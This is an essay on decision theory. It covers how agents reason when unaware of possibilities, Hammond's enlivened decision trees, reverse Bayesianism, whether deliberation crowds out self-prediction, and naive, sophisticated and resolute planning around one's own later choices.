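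Some economists had hoped to model unawareness by letting an agent reason badly about a fixed list of states. In one such model, a dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a strange dog does. One night there is no sound. Sherlock Holmes concludes that neither broke in, but Watson draws no conclusion and still considers it possible that the man did, that the strange dog did, or that neither did. He seems unaware of the man, because he doesn't know that there was one, doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on at every level. But "Watson is unaware of the man" is true only in the state where neither broke in, and in the model he is aware of that event. So he is aware of being unaware of the man, which makes no sense.

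Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to using states as both the economist's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of groundwater, the states she considers should leave open whether the water table falls, but in a standard model every statement is either true or false in every state. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with additional, subjective states in which a statement can be neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, develop a generalized state-space model that allows several people to be unaware of different things. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard states but revises the assumption that the agent knows whatever is true in all of them.

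Each branch of a decision tree stands for both something that can happen and something the agent takes into account. A tree with a branch for the survey may correctly show what the agency can do, but it misdescribes how the agency reasons before anyone has thought of a survey.

### Odysseus and the Sirens

Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* is an attempt to keep decision trees for agents who expect to discover things. His main example is Odysseus, whom other writers usually discuss as a man who foresees his own weakness. In Hammond's reading, the enchantress Circe gives Odysseus a series of larger and larger trees:

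| Tree | Choices | Possible endings |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sailors' | Sail past the island or take a detour | Home early, home late |
| With Circe's warning | Having sailed near and heard the Sirens, go on or stay | Home early, home late, death |
| With her first advice | Before coming within earshot, stop everyone's ears with wax or don't | Home early, home late, death |
| With her final advice | Stop only the crew's ears, and have Odysseus tied to the mast | As before, or hearing the Sirens and surviving |

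The best choice changes each time Odysseus learns something new. In the earlier sailors' tree, it is to sail past the island. Circe's warning makes the detour better, since no sailor who heard the Sirens has ever had the willpower to leave. Wax makes the short route best again, and once Odysseus knows about the ropes, he prefers to listen. Ordinary learning rules out some of the possibilities an agent started with, but Odysseus gains new ones, which Hammond calls enlivening the tree.

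Circe finishes advising Odysseus before he sails, so he can use an ordinary decision tree, the last of the four trees, to make his choice. The earlier sailors discovered the Sirens too late to use any tree. Hammond accepts that decision theory can't help an agent who makes no allowance for surprises, and that an agent who can describe every possible surprise needs only an ordinary tree. His theory is for an agent who suspects that her tree is incomplete but can't say exactly what is missing.

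### How to enliven a tree and cut it short

In the July 2025 version of the paper, Hammond starts with an ordinary finite tree and changes it as follows.

1. He chooses a branch of the tree, leading from one node to the next, and inserts a new node in the middle of it. This enlivenment node is a chance node at which something unforeseen either happens or doesn't.
2. If nothing unforeseen happens, the agent continues to the old next node, and everything after it stays the same.
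3. If something does happen, she goes to a new node, where a new subtree begins. It can contain options, outcomes and states that the old tree lacked.
4. The agent gives the surprise a probability η, greater than zero and less than one. If η were zero, there would be no reason to insert the node, and if it were one, the new subtree should simply replace the old one.
5. Since she usually can't describe the new subtree in full, she cuts it off at some point, perhaps right at its start. The place where she cuts is a truncation node. She writes a number there, her subjective evaluation, which estimates the value that backward induction would have given if she could have analysed the missing part.

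She then solves the tree by backward induction as usual. The value of an enlivenment node is

(1 − η) × value of the old subtree + η × value of the new one.

Suppose a sailor values getting home early at 10 and getting home late at 6. He has never heard of the Sirens, but he thinks the short route past their island carries a 0.1 chance of meeting something unforeseen, which he values at −50. The short route is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so he takes the detour, which is worth 6. If he had valued the unforeseen event at −20, the short route would have been worth 7 and he would have taken it. His choice therefore depends on a number for which he has almost no evidence.

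Chess players use truncation nodes whenever they look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting position. Some chess programs estimate a position's value by simulating many continuations with partly random moves and averaging the results, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Hammond suggests that agents could use similar methods in other decisions, or work through a few important scenarios, as some businesses do. But a chess program can simulate continuations because the rules specify every legal move, whereas the early sailor has no such rules for what might be on the island.

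In the January 2026 version, Hammond also allows the tree to grow at its ends, so an apparent outcome can turn out to be a node with more of the tree after it. Neither version inserts anything before the root. If the agent discovers a new option for the choice she faces now, she should redraw the tree. She can allow for such discoveries in advance by adding a branch for further thought and putting the enlivenment node there. The earlier example, in which an analysis has a 0.4 chance of revealing an option worth 10, can be read this way, with 10 as her subjective evaluation of an option she has yet to think of.

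### Hammond's main result and its conditions

In earlier work, including *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond argued that a rational agent must maximize expected utility in ordinary decision trees. His argument assumes that what she does in a tree, or any later part of it, depends only on which consequences, or lotteries over consequences, she can obtain. It also assumes continuity, which rules out her caring so much about one outcome that no chance of another could compensate for even a slightly lower chance of it.

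The main result of his 2025 paper is that the same conclusion holds for trees the agent has enlivened and cut short. It holds because he treats subjective evaluations as further outcomes on the same utility scale. The tree must be finite, so enlivening must stop after finitely many steps, although new parts may themselves be enlivened, as in Circe's advice. Every branch of a chance node must also have positive probability.

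This determines what an agent should do once she has her probabilities and evaluations, but not which ones she should have. An agent who ignores every surprise and one who is terrified of them can both satisfy Hammond's theorem. Hammond says that full rationality would require her to justify her evaluations as well as her utilities and probabilities.

Hammond also recommends a procedure for revising the tree. After each choice, the agent drops the parts of the tree she can no longer reach, uses the time this saves to enrich the rest, and then chooses again. His example of someone who failed to do this is the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, who in 2006 allowed the program Deep Fritz to checkmate him in one move. Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated the line many times, starting several moves earlier. Hammond attributes the mistake to Kramnik keeping to his earlier picture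 of the game instead of looking afresh at the position.

### What happens to the old probabilities

An agent who discovers a possibility has to give it some probability and reduce the total she gives to the others. Suppose the walker gives rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.4. Then she realizes that there could be a warm fog, which is neither. Ordinary updating can't make this change, because she was certain that it would either rain or stay dry, which left zero probability for fog.

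The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that she keep the ratios between her old probabilities. If she gives fog 0.20, the remaining 0.80 is divided in the ratio of three to two:

| | Rain | Dry | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | not in the model |
| After | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The name comes from how ordinary updating restores her earlier probabilities. If she learns that there is no fog, her probability of rain becomes 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6, as before. Hammond's construction has the same effect because it inserts an enlivenment node with η = 0.20 before the weather node and leaves the old subtree and its probabilities unchanged.

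Her choice can change even though the ratio doesn't. Before she thought of fog, taking the waterproof was worth 12 and leaving it at home was worth 11. Suppose a walk in warm fog is worth 6 with the waterproof, which is stifling, and 12 without it. Taking it is now worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8, and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 12 = 11.2, so she leaves it at home.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. The walker could equally have given fog 0.05, with 0.57 for rain and 0.38 for dry weather. Schipper adds that it is unclear why she should trust the old ratio when the list of possibilities behind it turned out to be defective.

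*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) argues that the old ratios shouldn't always survive, and that the existing arguments for keeping them are not compelling. Suppose, for example, that the walker thinks rain and dry weather equally likely until she sees her neighbour carrying an umbrella. She believes he is three times as likely to carry one before rain, so she now gives rain a probability of 0.75. Then she realises that he may use the umbrella as a walking stick and carry it every day. If she becomes convinced of this, the umbrella is no evidence about the weather, and she should go back to 0.5. Her ratio of rain to dry weather then falls from 3:1 to 1:1 only because she has thought of another explanation for what she saw.

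Steele and Stefánsson start from the maxim that learning should not change beliefs it doesn't directly affect, and they defend a more restricted principle in place of reverse Bayesianism. The maxim supports keeping the ratio when the walker thinks of fog, assuming that fog has no bearing on whether rain is likelier than dry weather. It doesn't support keeping the ratio in the umbrella case.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by separating two stages: working out how the agent's new set of possibilities relates to her old one, and then extending her beliefs to the new set. He argues that the counterexamples show that we need a theory of how the possibilities change before we can properly state a rule like reverse Bayesianism. Another reply is that the walker first thinks of the walking stick, keeping her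 ratio of probabilities, and then reassesses her evidence. This saves the rule, but the rule then no longer determines what she should believe at the end.

Hammond replies that Steele and Stefánsson's exceptions fall outside the changes his trees allow, in which every probability is positive and the old subtrees stay intact. He accepts that considering only such changes is a limitation. This limitation is serious for an agent who is still deliberating, because a new thought often changes how she interprets what she already knows. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original theory in another way, by letting a discovery rule out some of the old states.

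Schipper shows that even slight doubt about one's old probabilities can make their ratio change. Suppose the walker gives 0.9 to the hypothesis that rain and dry weather are equally likely and 0.1 to the hypothesis that rain is twice as likely, and she acts on whichever hypothesis she trusts most. She then discovers a possibility that can be added to the first hypothesis in ten ways and to the second in only one. If she divides the 0.9 equally, each extension of the first hypothesis gets 0.09. The single extension of the second still has 0.1, so she switches to it. Every extension preserves the ratio of the hypothesis it came from, but the ratio she acts on has changed. If she averaged over all the extensions instead of picking one, her overall ratio would stay the same.

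### Could one tree contain every discovery?

An economist might reply that an outsider who knew enough could draw one tree containing everything the agent may think of. The agent's discoveries would be chance nodes, so the tree wouldn't have to grow. Karni and Vierø (2016) take a step in this direction by modeling an agent who expects that she may learn of consequences she can't now imagine. They derive from her choices how likely she thinks this is and what utility she assigns to such consequences.

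Hammond objects to models that use an augmented space of conceivable states. The agent in his own theory knows she may be unaware of some things, but she can't build a practical model from all conceivable states. He also thinks it unreasonable to assume an omniscient analyst who could build one for her. An investor, for example, saves money to spend later on goods that may not have been invented yet. Hammond applies the same objection to his own theory. A fully enlivened tree that could never grow again would itself be a universal model, so he emphasizes trees whose growth no single model can fully describe.

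In a single choice, the two approaches can lead to the same calculation, with one number for the chance of a surprise and another for its value. They differ on whether those numbers must be based on a complete list of possibilities. Hammond gives good reasons to think that an agent could never use such a list, but he doesn't prove that none exists. Chess, his example of how unreasonable the omniscient analyst is, does have a complete tree. His theorem also assumes that the tree eventually stops growing, so there is a final tree that includes every addition. For problems of this kind, the economist is right that one tree can represent everything from outside. The investor's case is more doubtful, because the outsider would have to know of inventions that nobody has made.

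Even a complete tree drawn by an outside modeller has to show what the agent is aware of at each point, or it will give her options she can't deliberately choose. Game theorists have worked out how to do this for several players. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, use a collection of trees, all visible to the modeller. A player at a given node may believe she is playing a smaller game than the one the modeller has drawn, and she chooses according to the game she believes she is playing. Schipper has also studied games in which players discover new moves by playing, so they play a different game the next time.

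A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post by Sami Petersen, raised a similar issue by asking whether it might be a mistake to use decision trees as the main model of an agent's environment. The post uses a version of the trees Hammond defined in 1988 to examine whether agents can avoid choosing badly over time when they neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. Petersen answered that the results assume nothing about the tree's size or complexity, and that they apply whenever some tree faithfully represents the problem and the agent follows the appropriate principles of choice with respect to it.

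This is a good answer to the worry that real problems are too big. It leaves open whether a faithful tree exists when the agent's reasoning affects the problem. An agent also can't apply any principle to a branch it hasn't thought of. Petersen has another result for agents with the wrong tree, who may give probability zero to events that will occur. According to Petersen, such an agent still does as well as its knowledge and values allow, and its mistakes come from its beliefs rather than from gaps in its preferences. But wrongly giving an event probability zero differs from being unaware of it in Schipper's sense. The early sailors had never considered wax, so they weren't certain that it would fail to protect them.

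## Whether predicting one's own choice removes options

An agent's decision tree may include an option that she is certain she won't take. Suppose the walker always takes her waterproof and, knowing this, is certain that she will take it today. She gives rain a probability of 0.2, so taking the waterproof is worth 14 and leaving it at home is worth 17. If her tree includes only actions she thinks she might take, it has no branch for leaving the waterproof at home. Taking it is then her best option, however little it is worth, because it is her only one.

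If she keeps the branch, she may be unable to put a value on it. The evidential formula uses the probability of rain given that she leaves the waterproof at home, which the usual definition makes a ratio:

P(rain | leave) = P(rain & leave) / P(leave).

Both numbers on the right are zero, so the ratio is undefined, and so is the option's expected utility. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them as ratios. The walker seems to know how likely rain is if she leaves her waterproof behind, whether or not she ever will. The philosopher Frank Ramsey took the same view in 1929, as Liu and Price (2019) note in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. He thought a person could have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p.

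This gives the branch a value but doesn't settle whether the branch belongs in the tree. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two claims that would keep the problem from arising. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

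The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for many things other than one's own choices. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq, so the strong thesis rules out both.

An agent can even give her acts probabilities without meaning to. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem thinks that the predictor is right 99 times in 100 whichever choice she makes, and also 99 times in 100 whichever prediction he has made. Let a be the probability that she takes the closed box alone, and b the probability that he predicted it. Then

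a = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b) and b = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a),

and the only solution is a = b = 0.5. She has given herself an even chance of either choice just by describing the predictor. Rabinowicz, who sets out the general calculation, points out that evidential decision theory needs only the figures for each choice, and these leave a open.

### Spohn's principle

In the 1970s Spohn proposed that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is deciding among. His simplest reason was that these probabilities would not affect the decision. An agent considers what each act may lead to and how much she would like those outcomes, and then takes the act she likes best, however probable it was that she would take it.

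Spohn defends the principle again in a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*. Once an agent has found the best act, she can easily predict that she will perform it, but this prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it. The principle covers only the acts she is now choosing between. She may assign probabilities to her later acts, because she is then really predicting what situation she will be in. In an early example, Spohn said he was unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, meaning that he was unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best.

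An ordinary decision tree already follows this principle, since the branches at a choice node have no probabilities. Spohn infers that the acts have no causes in the agent's model, though they have causes in the world. An observer's model may include the causes of the agent's act, and deleting the arrows that lead to the act turns the observer's model into the agent's. The observer can therefore draw a chance node where the agent draws a choice node, and both models can be right.

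The economist Itzhak Gilboa defended a similar view in *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (1994). Hájek says that Gilboa and Spohn both state their position mainly as a rule for modeling rational agents. Such a rule is easier to defend than the claim that a deliberating agent has no opinion about what she will do, because a model can leave out opinions she has.

Rabinowicz replies that a useless probability may still be harmless. The walker has years of evidence about her habits, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine it, so it's unclear why she should give up the opinion she based on it. He also thinks the probabilities can be useful. If an option looks poor and she is unlikely to choose it, she can save time by thinking less about it. Spohn answers that this turns decision theory into a theory of the process of deliberation, which he considers something entirely different.

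Hájek thinks probabilities exist mainly to express uncertainty, and someone who hasn't decided is uncertain what she will do. He quotes a comparison by the philosopher Edward Elliott: in Savage's theory, how much an agent would like it to rain plays no part in her choice, but nobody concludes that she has no preference about the weather.

These replies succeed against the claim that the agent has no such probabilities, but they are weaker against Spohn's rule for models. The walker's long habit of taking the waterproof doesn't change what either option is worth to her, so her decision tree can omit it. The habit would matter if her choice were evidence about the weather, and such cases are the hardest for Spohn's rule.

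### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn's other argument from 1977 uses the common view that a person's probability for something is the rate at which she would bet on it. If she thinks 9 is a fair price for a bet that pays 20 if it rains, her probability of rain is 9/20, or 0.45.

Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. Suppose act A is worth 4 less to an agent than act B. Somebody offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A. If she takes the bet and does A, she gains 5, which is more than the 4 she gives up by not doing B, so she should accept. Now suppose the bet costs 4 and pays 6. The ratio of price to prize is still two to three, but she would gain only 2, so she should refuse and do B. Whether she accepts depends on the size of the gain, not the ratio. She therefore has no betting rate for A, and if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for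 A.

The argument assumes she is certain that she will do A once she has bet on it. If she had any doubt, she might refuse the larger bet too, for fear of losing 10. But someone who is certain that she will do whatever is best, and can work out what that is, gives one of her acts a probability of one. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would then require the weak thesis to be false.

Rabinowicz repairs the argument by assuming only that the offer of a bet makes A more probable. Nobody can measure a probability with a bet that changes it. However, an offer made today can also change how likely someone is to do something next week, so the repaired argument counts against assigning probabilities to future acts, which Spohn's later principle allows.

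Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting rate for an act she is deliberating about, and concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek supports this with an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he would win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake. The bet would change his probability, but that doesn't mean he had none before.

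Rabinowicz even describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal the missing number. The agent undertakes either to buy or to sell a bet on A, whichever the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. The arrangement gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Suppose her probability for A is 0.3 and the bet pays 10:

| Price | Value of buying | Value of selling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
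| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

If she judges the arrangement by the worse of the two values, she accepts it only at a price of 3, which reveals the 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other party will demand. His method also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under such uncertainty, and under a rival rule she would refuse at every price.

### Levi's argument

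The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the debate its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his view, an act is an option for an agent only if performing it is compatible with everything she is certain of. The walker who is certain that she will take her waterproof therefore has no choice to make, even if she has the power to leave it behind.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) corrects Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis. A deliberating agent can be certain that she will choose one of her options, but she must not rule out any particular one. Assigning an option probability zero doesn't always rule it out. If she could pick any one of infinitely many equally probable acts, each would have probability zero, but any of them might still happen.

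His argument for the strong thesis also begins with a bet. Suppose act *a* is worth 10 to the agent and act *b* is worth 6, and she can buy a bet that pays 5 if she does *a*.

1. Even if the bet costs 5, doing a and taking the bet is worth 10, as much as doing a without it. She should be willing to pay up to the full prize, so her betting rate for a is one.
2. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will do a.
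3. If she is certain that she will do a, then b is not an option for her.
4. The same reasoning applies to any act that is worse than another, so her only options are the best ones.

Rules of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out, a result Levi calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid it, he denies that the agent has probabilities for her options.

Rabinowicz objects to step 1 because a person may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he won't want to accelerate. Similarly, the agent's willingness to do *a* and bet on it doesn't show what she would pay for the bet alone. Levi answers that the agent can't have such doubts, because an option is something she is certain to carry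 out if she chooses it. He adds that if she considers the bet alone, she must be treating her act as outside her control, and then she isn't deliberating about it.

Hájek objects to steps 2 and 3. A rational person has evidence that people sometimes choose badly, and needn't be certain that she will be an exception. Even if she were certain of choosing one of the best acts, she might have to deliberate to find out which those were, and until then she couldn't rule out the others. Step 3 depends on what "option" means, and Hájek takes an option to be something a person is able to do. When he is certain that he will order the red wine, he is still able to order the white, and comparing the two can confirm that he is right to prefer the red.

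Hájek's reading fits the walker better. She is certain that she will take the waterproof, but only because she always has, and that is a poor reason not to consider leaving it at home. Levi could reply that she should give up her certainty before she deliberates, but she would then be setting aside good evidence to satisfy a definition. A condition that Rabinowicz mentions in a note is a better test. An act is not an option for an agent if she believes that she won't do it and that she wouldn't do it even if she considered it. The walker may well think that she would leave the waterproof at home if she considered it, and in that case the branch for leaving it stays in the tree.

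Levi also allows that an agent can coherently have opinions about what she will choose, as long as she doesn't use them to calculate expected utilities. He calls such opinions "a useless epiphenomenon". This position is close to Spohn's, and it leaves the critics less to dispute than the slogan suggests.

### What may be right in the thesis

James Joyce, who attacked Levi's thesis in 2002, agrees with part of it. He holds that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a mistake. But he gives probabilities for acts another role, in which an agent grows more confident that she is deciding on A as A comes to look better, and has made her decision when she becomes certain of it. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), Joyce uses a model in which these probabilities change step by step. An act that currently looks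 poor becomes less probable, but its probability can't drop to zero at once, because that would remove the act from later consideration.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce describes a special kind of belief about one's own decision, which Ramsey would have called an intention. Ramsey distinguished finding out whether something is true from having the power to make it true, and he put one's present choice in the second category.

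In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer an objection that both Rabinowicz and Hájek had raised. The objection is that, if the strong thesis is true, an agent's probability for an act vanishes when she starts deliberating and reappears when she stops, though she has learned nothing that would justify either change. Liu and Price compare her to Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now pacing the garden as she thinks it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. Anyone who takes time to revise her beliefs has gaps of this kind. Marple still has her old probability in the sense that she remembers it, but it no longer guides her.

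They also offer a deeper reason, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your state of mind. Similarly, if a landlady asks whether you will have toast, you consider whether to have it. If she then asks whether you expect to order toast today, she seems to have repeated her question. You could answer from evidence about your past breakfasts, but you would no longer be making up your mind. On this account, deliberation excludes forecasting one's act from evidence, but not knowing what one will do because one has decided.

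*Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws the same distinction. In its example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts, and they tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. Your prediction is based on evidence that you will go, whereas someone who decides to go for a walk bases her view of her future on reasons for going.

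Hájek's best counterexample concerns someone who studies an agent's situation, works out how likely each choice is, and then discovers that she is the agent. It would be odd if her estimates disappeared. Liu and Price reply that she now has to decide what to do, and that she can't do this by consulting the estimates. This explains why she should stop relying on the estimates, but not why she should give them up. Vavova argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. As Vavova introduces it, the thesis concerns whether a deliberating agent may rationally take evidence about her likely choice into account, which is a different question from whether she has such evidence.

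### Correct forecasts that the agent need not believe

In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, considered self-prediction from an observer's point of view. Suppose an observer knows everything about the walker's brain, calculates that she will take the waterproof, and doesn't tell her. His forecast may be correct, but she wouldn't necessarily be right to believe it, because believing it would change the brain state he based it on.

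The observer can try to allow for this effect. Whether he succeeds depends on how she would respond:

| | If she believes she will take it | If she believes she will leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady walker | Takes it | Takes it |
| Obliging walker | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Contrary walker | Leaves it | Takes it |

Any forecast would become false if the contrary walker believed it, but either forecast would come true if the obliging walker believed it. If the observer tells the obliging walker that she will take the waterproof and she believes him, she will be right. If she instead believes that she will leave the waterproof behind, she will also be right. In MacKay's view, she need not believe such a forecast unless she already accepts it, whereas a fact about the weather is the same whatever she believes.

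The argument doesn't apply to the steady walker, whose act doesn't depend on what she believes about it, so it doesn't prove that agents can never predict their own choices. But the observer's tree for the contrary walker is correct only as long as she doesn't use it, as was the case with the tree that gave the scholar a 0.2 chance of writing her review.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the stronger claim that even someone who knows everything about a free agent and her situation can't always predict what she will do, although she doesn't choose at random. A clear example is a contrary agent who sees every forecast and acts against it, so that no forecast shown to her comes true. But an observer can avoid this problem by keeping his forecast to himself, so the example limits only what he can truthfully announce, not what he can know.

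The obliging walker has what the philosopher David Velleman calls epistemic freedom. She may believe what she likes about her act, because her belief will make itself true. Joyce, as Liu and Price describe his view, thinks agents are normally in this position about their own decisions. On that view, a forecast cannot remove an option, because the agent is always entitled to form the opposite belief by deciding the other way.

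### What the branches stand for

Whether a belief about oneself can remove a branch also depends on what an option is. Suppose the walker's waterproof is in a cupboard that she doesn't know is locked. Her tree has a branch for taking the waterproof, but she can't take it. Given what she knows, she may still be sensible to decide to take it.

Brian Hedden proposed in 2012 that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make. The walker can decide to take the waterproof even though the cupboard is locked, so the branch for that decision belongs in the tree. Hedden wanted options to be things the agent can do and to depend only on her state of mind, so that two people who think exactly alike have the same options. On his view, predicting that she won't decide on something doesn't remove the option. A belief about herself removes it only if the belief makes her unable to decide that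 way. Someone convinced that she can't swim a river, for example, may be unable to decide to swim it, though she can still decide to try.

Justis Koon replied in *Options Must Be External* (2020) that Hedden's two requirements can't both hold. He used a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt had made famous. Someone has a mind exactly like the walker's, but a hidden device would stop her if she were about to decide to leave the waterproof at home. She can't make that decision, so if options depend only on the mind, the walker doesn't have that option either. One can imagine such a device for any decision, so nobody would have any options.

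Koon concludes that a person's options depend partly on facts outside her mind. A change in her beliefs about herself therefore changes the branches of her decision tree only if it also changes what she can do. But because she can't detect the device, she may not know which branches the tree should have, even when an observer could draw it correctly.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2021) concerns how to describe an agent's options. A description shouldn't include anything the agent is unsure she can bring about, but it should be detailed enough to tell all her available acts apart. These demands often conflict. An archer may be unsure whether she will hit the target, so "hit the target" fails the first demand, but "shoot" fails the second because it doesn't distinguish aiming a little higher from aiming a little lower. If she loses confidence in her aim, she may have to redescribe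 a branch and put a chance node after it. Merely predicting that she won't shoot gives her no reason to redescribe the branch, because it doesn't make her any less sure of what she would bring about if she did shoot.

On Levi's account, an agent's beliefs about her own choices change the tree the most, since being certain that she won't do something immediately removes it as an option. He also argues that her later options aren't yet available to her at the root, where she can only predict which of them she will take. He therefore denies that a decision tree is equivalent to a table with a row for every plan, since a plan like the scholar's "accept and write" is not yet an option at the root.

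## Planning around one's own later choices

The scholar could write the review, but if she accepts, she will keep putting it off and the journal will never get it. Accepting and writing is still worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting and failing to write is worth 0. This is essentially Jackson and Pargetter's version of Professor Procrastinate.

Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that she ought to decline. In their view, whether she ought to do something depends on what would happen if she did it, including what she would freely do afterwards. Possibilists say that she ought to accept, because accepting is the first step of the best course of action open to her, and only her own later choices would stop her from completing it.

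Actualists and possibilists disagree about which of the scholar's two trees should guide her. In the actualist's tree, her later conduct is a chance node and accepting is worth 0, while in the possibilist's it is a choice node and accepting is worth 10.

If the scholar follows the possibilist's advice, she brings about the worst of the three outcomes, and an editor who knew her would urge her to decline. But actualism seems to excuse people from duties because of their own faults. Suppose a man would wreck his neighbour's car unless he slashed its tyres first. Actualism seems to imply that he should slash the tyres, even though he could leave the car alone.

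Actualists can soften this by adding that the scholar ought to accept and write, since the result would be best if she did both. They then hold that she ought to accept and write but ought not to accept, which sounds contradictory because she can't accept and write without accepting. Jackson and Pargetter endorse both claims. They compare "accept and write" with the other complete plans but "accept" only with "decline", and they evaluate each option by what would happen if she took it.

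Douglas Portmore defends an intermediate position, securitism, on which a course of action is open to the scholar only if her present intentions would secure it. She can choose "accept and write" now if a firm resolution today would get the review written, but not if she would put off writing no matter what she resolved. The right tree therefore depends on how much control she has now over her later choices.

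### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The scholar may value the review just as highly next month and still fail to write it. Economists have mostly studied a different case, in which a person's preferences change and she sees the change coming. Robert Strotz began this work in an article of 1955–56, Hammond generalized it in 1976, and the philosopher Edward McClennen examined it at length in 1990. They discuss three ways of planning:

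- A naive agent chooses the plan that is best by her present preferences and takes its first step. At the next choice node she does the same with whatever preferences she has by then.
- A sophisticated agent first predicts what she will choose at each later node, given the preferences she will have there. Among the plans she would really carry out, she chooses the one that is best by her present preferences.
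- A resolute agent chooses the plan that is best by her present preferences and carries it out, even if she would later prefer to do something else.

Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, describes a guest who is going to a dinner party in the country, where there is no public transport. She can drive there or take a taxi. If she drives, she will have to decide at the end of the evening, when she is pleasantly drunk, whether to drive home or take a taxi and fetch the car the next day. While sober, she thinks that driving home drunk carries a serious risk of an accident or of being caught by the police. Once drunk, she will think that the police are no danger and that an accident is no likelier than usual. Her plans have these values:

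| | Judged while sober | Judged while drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, taxi home | −30 | −30 |
| Drive both ways | −50 | −5 |

If she is naive, she drives there intending to take a taxi home, because that plan has the highest sober value, −30. At the end of the evening, driving home looks better to her than taking a taxi (−5 against −30), so she drives. By her sober judgment, this is the worst of the three plans.

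If she is sophisticated, she foresees that taking the car there means driving it back, so she takes a taxi both ways, for −40 rather than −50. If she is resolute, she drives there, leaves the car and takes a taxi home, for −30.

Backward induction needs a single value for the choice at the end of the evening, but that choice now has two. The guest is predicted to drive home, which is worth −5 by her drunken judgment and −50 by her sober one. If she rolled back the tree using −5, she would take the car. Sophisticated choice, as defined here, uses her later preferences to predict what she will do and her present preferences to evaluate it.

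The scholar's case has the same pattern. If she is naive, she accepts and gets 0. If she is sophisticated, she solves the actualist's tree, declines, and gets 5. If she is resolute, she solves the possibilist's tree, carries out the solution, and gets 10.

### Power over a later self

A naive agent assumes that her later self will follow her plan. A sophisticated agent assumes that she can influence her later self only by changing the circumstances in which that self will choose. Suppose the guest can drive to the party and give her keys to the host, and that the embarrassment of doing so lowers the plan's value by 1. Without her keys, she will take a taxi home, so the plan is worth −31. A sophisticated guest prefers this to taking a taxi both ways.

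Strotz treated binding oneself in this way as an alternative to consistent planning. Spohn regards it as a special case of consistent planning, since the guest arranges things so that she will later choose the act she wants now.

A resolute agent needs no such arrangement, because she can settle a later act by deciding on it now. This is hard to express in the economists' models, which treat the agent at each node almost as a separate person. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari analysed the problem as a game between a person's successive selves. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn points out that resolute choice makes no sense in such a game, because one player can't make another player's decision. Resolute choice presupposes that all the selves are stages of one person.

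Even then, it is unclear why the guest should take the taxi at the end of the evening. By her judgment at that time, driving is better by 25, and she no longer holds the sober judgment that favoured the taxi. Hammond's theory treats each choice node as the root of a new tree, so it gives her no reason to defer to her earlier judgment. McClennen replies that resolute people do better by their own standards. The resolute guest gets −30, while the sophisticated one gets 10 less because she takes precautions against her own later choice. This is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't show that a person can become resolute by wanting to.

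Spohn's view has shifted. In *Strategic Rationality* he treats it as beyond dispute that a plan may include only later acts that will look best when the time comes, which rules out resolute choice whenever the agent will decide afresh. In the paper on preference change he finds McClennen's defence convincing. He concludes that sophisticated and resolute choice are each reasonable in some cases, and that we can't use the usual models to determine which cases those are.

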